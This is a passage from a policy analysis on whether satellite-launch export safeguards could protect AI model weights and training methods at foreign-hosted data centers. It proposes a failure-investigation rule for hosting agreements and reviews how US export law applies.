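The launch rules largely control physical access, which is the weakest point of newer protections such as encryption and attestation. Chip manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Encryption and attestation would protect the weights from most people who could reach the site only over a network, while badges, seals and guards would keep attackers away from the chips. The device that limits outgoing traffic would also have to be guarded, and someone would have to notice if it was moved.

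A treaty can also provide protections that a developer cannot get by contract. The newer launch agreements cover the host country's police, customs officers and accident investigators as well as its companies. Without such a treaty, a developer renting a building from a state-backed company would have to negotiate with those officials during a fire or after a raid.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough against the most capable states, and think the government may have to help. Under launch safeguards, American officials already approve who may enter, review the control plan, and train or supply the monitors. Monitors would need new skills to protect model weights, but the government could charge the exporter for the monitoring, as Congress has already arranged for launches.

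The launch record is encouraging on this narrower question. The best-documented leaks in China came through engineers' advice. Investigators did not confirm any theft from a launch site there, and the Pentagon knew of none in the following decade of monitored launches. Running a model abroad also requires less advice than launching a satellite did. A host that supplies power and cooling doesn't need to discuss how the model works, so the developer could keep their conversations short and reveal little.

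Launch safeguards offer only limited reassurance about protecting model weights. A half-hour lapse in guarding a satellite usually revealed little, but a lapse of the same length at a data center with no cap on outgoing traffic could let someone steal all of a model's weights. Small mistakes in guarding weights would therefore be tolerable only if the traffic cap and key controls were working at the time. The launch rules also worked best with hosts that had little to gain from stealing.

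American developers have already deployed models under far stricter rules than those of a commercial data center. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) records that the version of Claude for national security work runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and an approved network. The most capable version there was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the company's best model at the time. A host government might accept similar limits for its own ministries, but a company that wanted to sell AI services to a whole region probably would not.

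## Whether launch safeguards can protect training methods

A developer that only runs finished models at the hypothetical site has little to explain to its host. To train a new model there, it would have to bring in its training programs and data, along with people who can fix a training run that goes wrong. Badges, seals and cameras would protect the files much as they protect weights. They would do less to stop staff from revealing methods in conversation, which was how American engineers gave China's rocket makers the most help.

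### What there is to learn at a training site

The training code, which can run to tens of thousands of lines, divides the work among thousands of chips and restarts it after a breakdown. The data recipe specifies which documents to train on, how to clean them, and in what proportions and order to use them. The settings are a short list of numbers, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Developers keep all of this in files, but often don't record the reasons for their choices there.

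The judgment needed to train a model is held mostly by people. When a model's errors suddenly jump during training, an experienced engineer may know whether to suspect a broken chip, bad data or an unstable setting, and will remember which remedies failed last time.

A training method can exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a spy can copy it, steal it or draw it out in conversation. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted twenty specialists in AI and security. The specialists rated spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. This is the opinion of a small group, but it fits the launch record.

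The most valuable ideas may also be the easiest to steal. Participants said that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. With traffic capped at 4 megabytes a second, stealing a model's weights would take days, but a page of settings (about 4,000 bytes) would get through in a thousandth of a second.

Stolen methods, unlike stolen weights, can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Anyone who had obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have made all their later models much more useful. Many thieves lack the chips to use such a technique, but a host with large data centers of its own would already have them.

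### A training run that keeps failing

Suppose the developer trains a model at the site on 100,000 chips for 60 days. In the third week the run starts to fail about twice a day. Each time, the model's error rate, which should fall gradually, shoots up, and the engineers must return to the last saved copy of the weights. If the chips cost $2 an hour each to rent, every lost day costs $4.8 million. The host's engineers, the chip supplier and an insurer all want to know the cause.

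The host's engineers have noticed that the site's power draw drops by tens of megawatts at each failure, and they worry about their transformers. Under a form, fit and function rule, the developer can tell them the maximum power draw, how quickly it may rise and fall, how much heat the cooling system must remove, the number and speed of the network ports, and the times of the failures. The host needs these facts to run the building. The two sides would have listed them before the run began, as China and the United States did with sixteen facts about a satellite in 1988, so nobody would have to approve them again.

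Even this list reveals something, because the host owns the electricity meter. In a large run the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the power draw can rise and fall with each training step. The meter also shows how long the run lasted. If the host knows the number of chips and assumes that each completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it can estimate the size of the whole run:

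100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

From the hall's power use, the host can tell roughly how much computing the developer used to train the model, but not how the developer trained it. Batteries inside the American-controlled hall could smooth out the power swings from individual training steps, but they could not hide a two-month run.

Next, a host engineer asks what the computers are doing when the power drops for a few seconds between failures. In fact, they pause every half hour to save a copy of the weights. Saying so would describe the developer's procedure, even though it sounds harmless. The developer could say instead that the load may fall by up to 40 megawatts for 20 seconds, up to 50 times a day, which is all the host needs to protect its transformers. The developer's export control manager could approve those figures if the list covered them. The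 US government should see any explanation of the pauses before the host does.

The chip supplier suspects that some chips are making arithmetic mistakes without reporting them. The supplier can have their serial numbers, temperatures, voltages and error counts, since these describe its own product. But its engineers also ask for the program that was running when the errors occurred, which would show how the developer divides the model among chips and how precisely it stores numbers. The developer could instead write a test program that strains the chips in the same way but contains nothing of the model. If that doesn't reproduce the fault, the supplier's staff could examine the real code in the United States with the developer's permission. Showing it to the supplier's technicians in the host country would also need U.S. government approval, under a rule like the one for launches.

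The tests rule out both the building and the chips as the cause. The developer's researchers then find that the learning rate was too high for one batch of unusual documents. They lower it, remove the documents, and the run recovers. The host's engineers have watched more than two dozen failures and now see them stop, so they ask what changed. Naming the learning rate would reveal a lesson that took two weeks of work on 100,000 chips to learn. If an engineer guesses correctly, a nod would reveal just as much. Loral's reviewers gave away information in this way when they let Chinese engineers see which explanations they doubted. Only the US government should be able to permit an answer.

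The insurer's policy covers stoppages caused by the building or the chips but not by the developer's own mistakes, so the insurer wants proof of the cause. The developer can give it the dates, the hours lost and a one-word finding from an agreed list: building, chips, software or unknown. The logs behind the finding would reveal training methods, but a government-approved American reviewer could read them and send the insurer only the finding. The insurer would have to accept this arrangement before selling the policy, because after a loss it could refuse to cover the next run without a fuller explanation. That kind of pressure led to the reviews of 1995 and 1996.

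### A failure rule for a hosting agreement

ITAR already requires the State Department's express approval before Americans join an investigation of a failed foreign launch. A hosting agreement would need a similar rule for training. In plain words, it could read:

1. Before the first run, the developer and the host list the facts the host needs to operate the building. After a failure, the developer gives the host, its contractors, suppliers and insurers only those facts, except as this rule allows.
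2. Each side looks for faults in its own equipment. The host reports its findings to the developer. The developer tells the host whether the building met its specifications and provides the measurements that show it.
3. The developer's staff do not explain why training failed, suggest tests or remedies for it, or comment on anyone else's explanation. This applies even if everything they would say is public.
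4. Chip suppliers receive hardware records and specially written test programs. They see training code only in the United States.
5. Insurers receive a finding from an agreed list, made by a reviewer whom the US government has approved.
6. An American monitor attends every meeting about a failure and can end it.
7. Any exception needs the US government's written approval in advance. The developer applies for permission to hold failure meetings before the first run begins.
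8. The duty of silence about a run ends after two years unless the US government extends it.

The second clause protects the host from being blamed without evidence for a failure in the developer's software. The third clause would be the hardest to follow. Engineers who work side by side for months will find it hard not to react to a good guess, and at $4.8 million a day their managers will want everyone who can help in the room.

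It would be easier to keep the people who know the methods away from the host. Researchers could run the training from the United States, while a few building managers who had never seen the methods dealt with the host's staff. Hughes and Loral instead brought their best specialists into the meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend dividing knowledge among staff so that few people hold all of it. They acknowledge that, at their two highest security levels, a company would need isolated rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on its researchers' travel and communication, and might need the government's help to do this.

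### What American law covers

The third clause follows ITAR's defense-service rule, and Loral accepted in its 2002 settlement that the rule applies even when all the information is public. But the definition in the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* covers only munitions list items and the training of foreign forces, and an ordinary commercial language model is not on that list. An American engineer could therefore help the host fix its own training run without asking the State Department, unless the model was part of a weapon or the help amounted to training a foreign military unit.

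The EAR, the Commerce Department's export rules, focus on items rather than assistance. They also cover information, but according to Mayer Brown, it counts as "technology" only if it is required to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. Whether it then needs a license depends mainly on the control list, the destination and the recipient. The entry for model weights that Commerce deleted in November 2026 did not cover training methods. The new data center rule covers advanced chips and, as Morrison Foerster notes, their associated software and technology, which does not appear to include training methods. A developer can therefore generally share unpublished training methods with a friendly host without a license, unless other restrictions apply to the recipient.

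The EAR does not cover published information. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as anything the public can obtain and pass on freely, including papers in open libraries, talks at open conferences and posts on public websites. It also includes a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign reviewer, intending to make it public if a journal accepts it. Under these rules, an American could explain published training techniques to the host's engineers and apply them to the host's problem.

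The EAR's closest equivalent to the defense-service rule is a set of limits on what Americans do, wherever the information comes from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) implemented a law on Americans' activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (July 2024), the bureau proposed adding other military and intelligence users and military production. Even with those additions, the limits would not have covered help with an ordinary company's commercial model.

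The "deemed export" rule covers foreign employees. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR, releasing technology or source code (the instructions that programmers write) to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, but releasing object code (the version that machines run) does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau has said a brief look is not necessarily a release and a theoretical chance of access is not one. An engineer who walked a foreign colleague through unpublished training code would probably be releasing it, but would need a license only if sending the code to that colleague's country required one.

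The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, since withdrawn, also covered the company's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown warned that a broad reading of the letter could require licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems, even inside the United States. A control on training methods would raise the same licensing problem at any developer with foreign researchers.

Commerce could still act. It can send a company another such letter without a public comment period, as Lawfare pointed out, and Mayer Brown suggested that the department could put models above some technical threshold in a holding category for newly controlled items. A similar listing could cover unpublished training methods, but not advice built on public knowledge. To control that advice, Congress would have to create an equivalent of the defense-service rule, or Washington would have to write one into a hosting agreement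 or a chip license. A chip license would not work for approved companies in the UAE, which no longer need one. A general law would also face Hughes's free-speech argument.

### What would leak anyway

Strict rules at one foreign site would protect only the methods that rivals could not get elsewhere. Rivals work out some methods themselves. The Chinese developer DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests in early 2025 with about a tenth of the computing, partly through better methods. It put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The gap suggests that finding out what works is expensive, and publishing a recipe shares only some of what the developer learned. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) warned against making policy as if Chinese progress rested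 on theft alone, because China's AI engineers are innovative.

Developers that release open weights also reveal some of their methods, because specialists can study the weights for clues to how the developers built the model.

Employees can also carry training methods to a new employer. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes lawsuits in which AI companies accused departing employees of taking secrets in their last days at work, hiding the copying and going straight to a competitor. These are allegations, but even honest employees take their experience with them. A hosting agreement could stop the host from hiring the site's staff for a year or two, but it could not stop them from joining a rival elsewhere.

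A rival can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as training a second model on the first one's output. The rival needs access to the model but not to the data center, so the location of the servers makes little difference. Distillation does not reveal the original model's training code or the experiments behind it. Toner told the senators that several other factors help Chinese companies catch up at least as much as distillation does, and that American developers are also exposed to break-ins and disloyal insiders.

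Finally, methods age. Between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months because of better methods, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Over a year that comes to:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A company one year behind that stole all of the leader's training methods would gain as much as if it had nearly tripled its chips. After two years without new ideas, it would be behind again by a factor of about eight. These figures are averages, and some techniques keep their value for only weeks while others keep it for years. That is why the failure rule's requirement of silence expires after two years unless the government extends it.

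### Running only finished models abroad

The developer could avoid most of these problems by training at home and using foreign sites only for inference. The training code, data recipes and records of failed runs would stay in the United States. Breakdowns would also be easier to handle, because staff could reload the model on another server instead of diagnosing a two-month training run. The chip supplier might still ask questions, but most would concern hardware.

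Some methods would still go abroad, including developers' own techniques for making finished models faster and cheaper to run, such as storing weights with fewer digits or sending each question through only part of the model. The software for these techniques runs on the servers that hold the weights. A thief who broke into those servers could take both, and the weights would reveal some of the training methods.

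An agreement would also need a strict definition of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program grades its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights. Generating the answers is inference, but the purpose is training. Brookings counts both training and inference for research among the activities that carry the greatest risk abroad. The safest definition would limit the site to running released models for customers and bar any change to the weights there. The American computer that holds the decryption keys could enforce much of this by withholding them from any server running unapproved software.

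How much this limit would hurt developers depends on how they divide their computing between training and inference. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will need more electricity than training from 2027 onward. It also cites a 2025 report in which the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI called the trend unclear, because developers might respond to demand by training larger models. If McKinsey is right, developers could put a large share of their new capacity abroad without training there. They would mainly lose the cheap power and foreign capital that make some of them want to train abroad.

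Training abroad has one security advantage over running inference there. An inference site has to send answers to the public, but a training site could run with almost no outgoing connection, and the developer could fly the finished weights home on an encrypted drive. This would make the weights much harder to steal over a network. But the site would hold the developer's newest model, possibly before anyone had finished testing it, and the methods that produced it. Researchers in the United States also could not run such an isolated site remotely, so the developer would have to either keep a network link to them or send its best-informed engineers to live in the host country.
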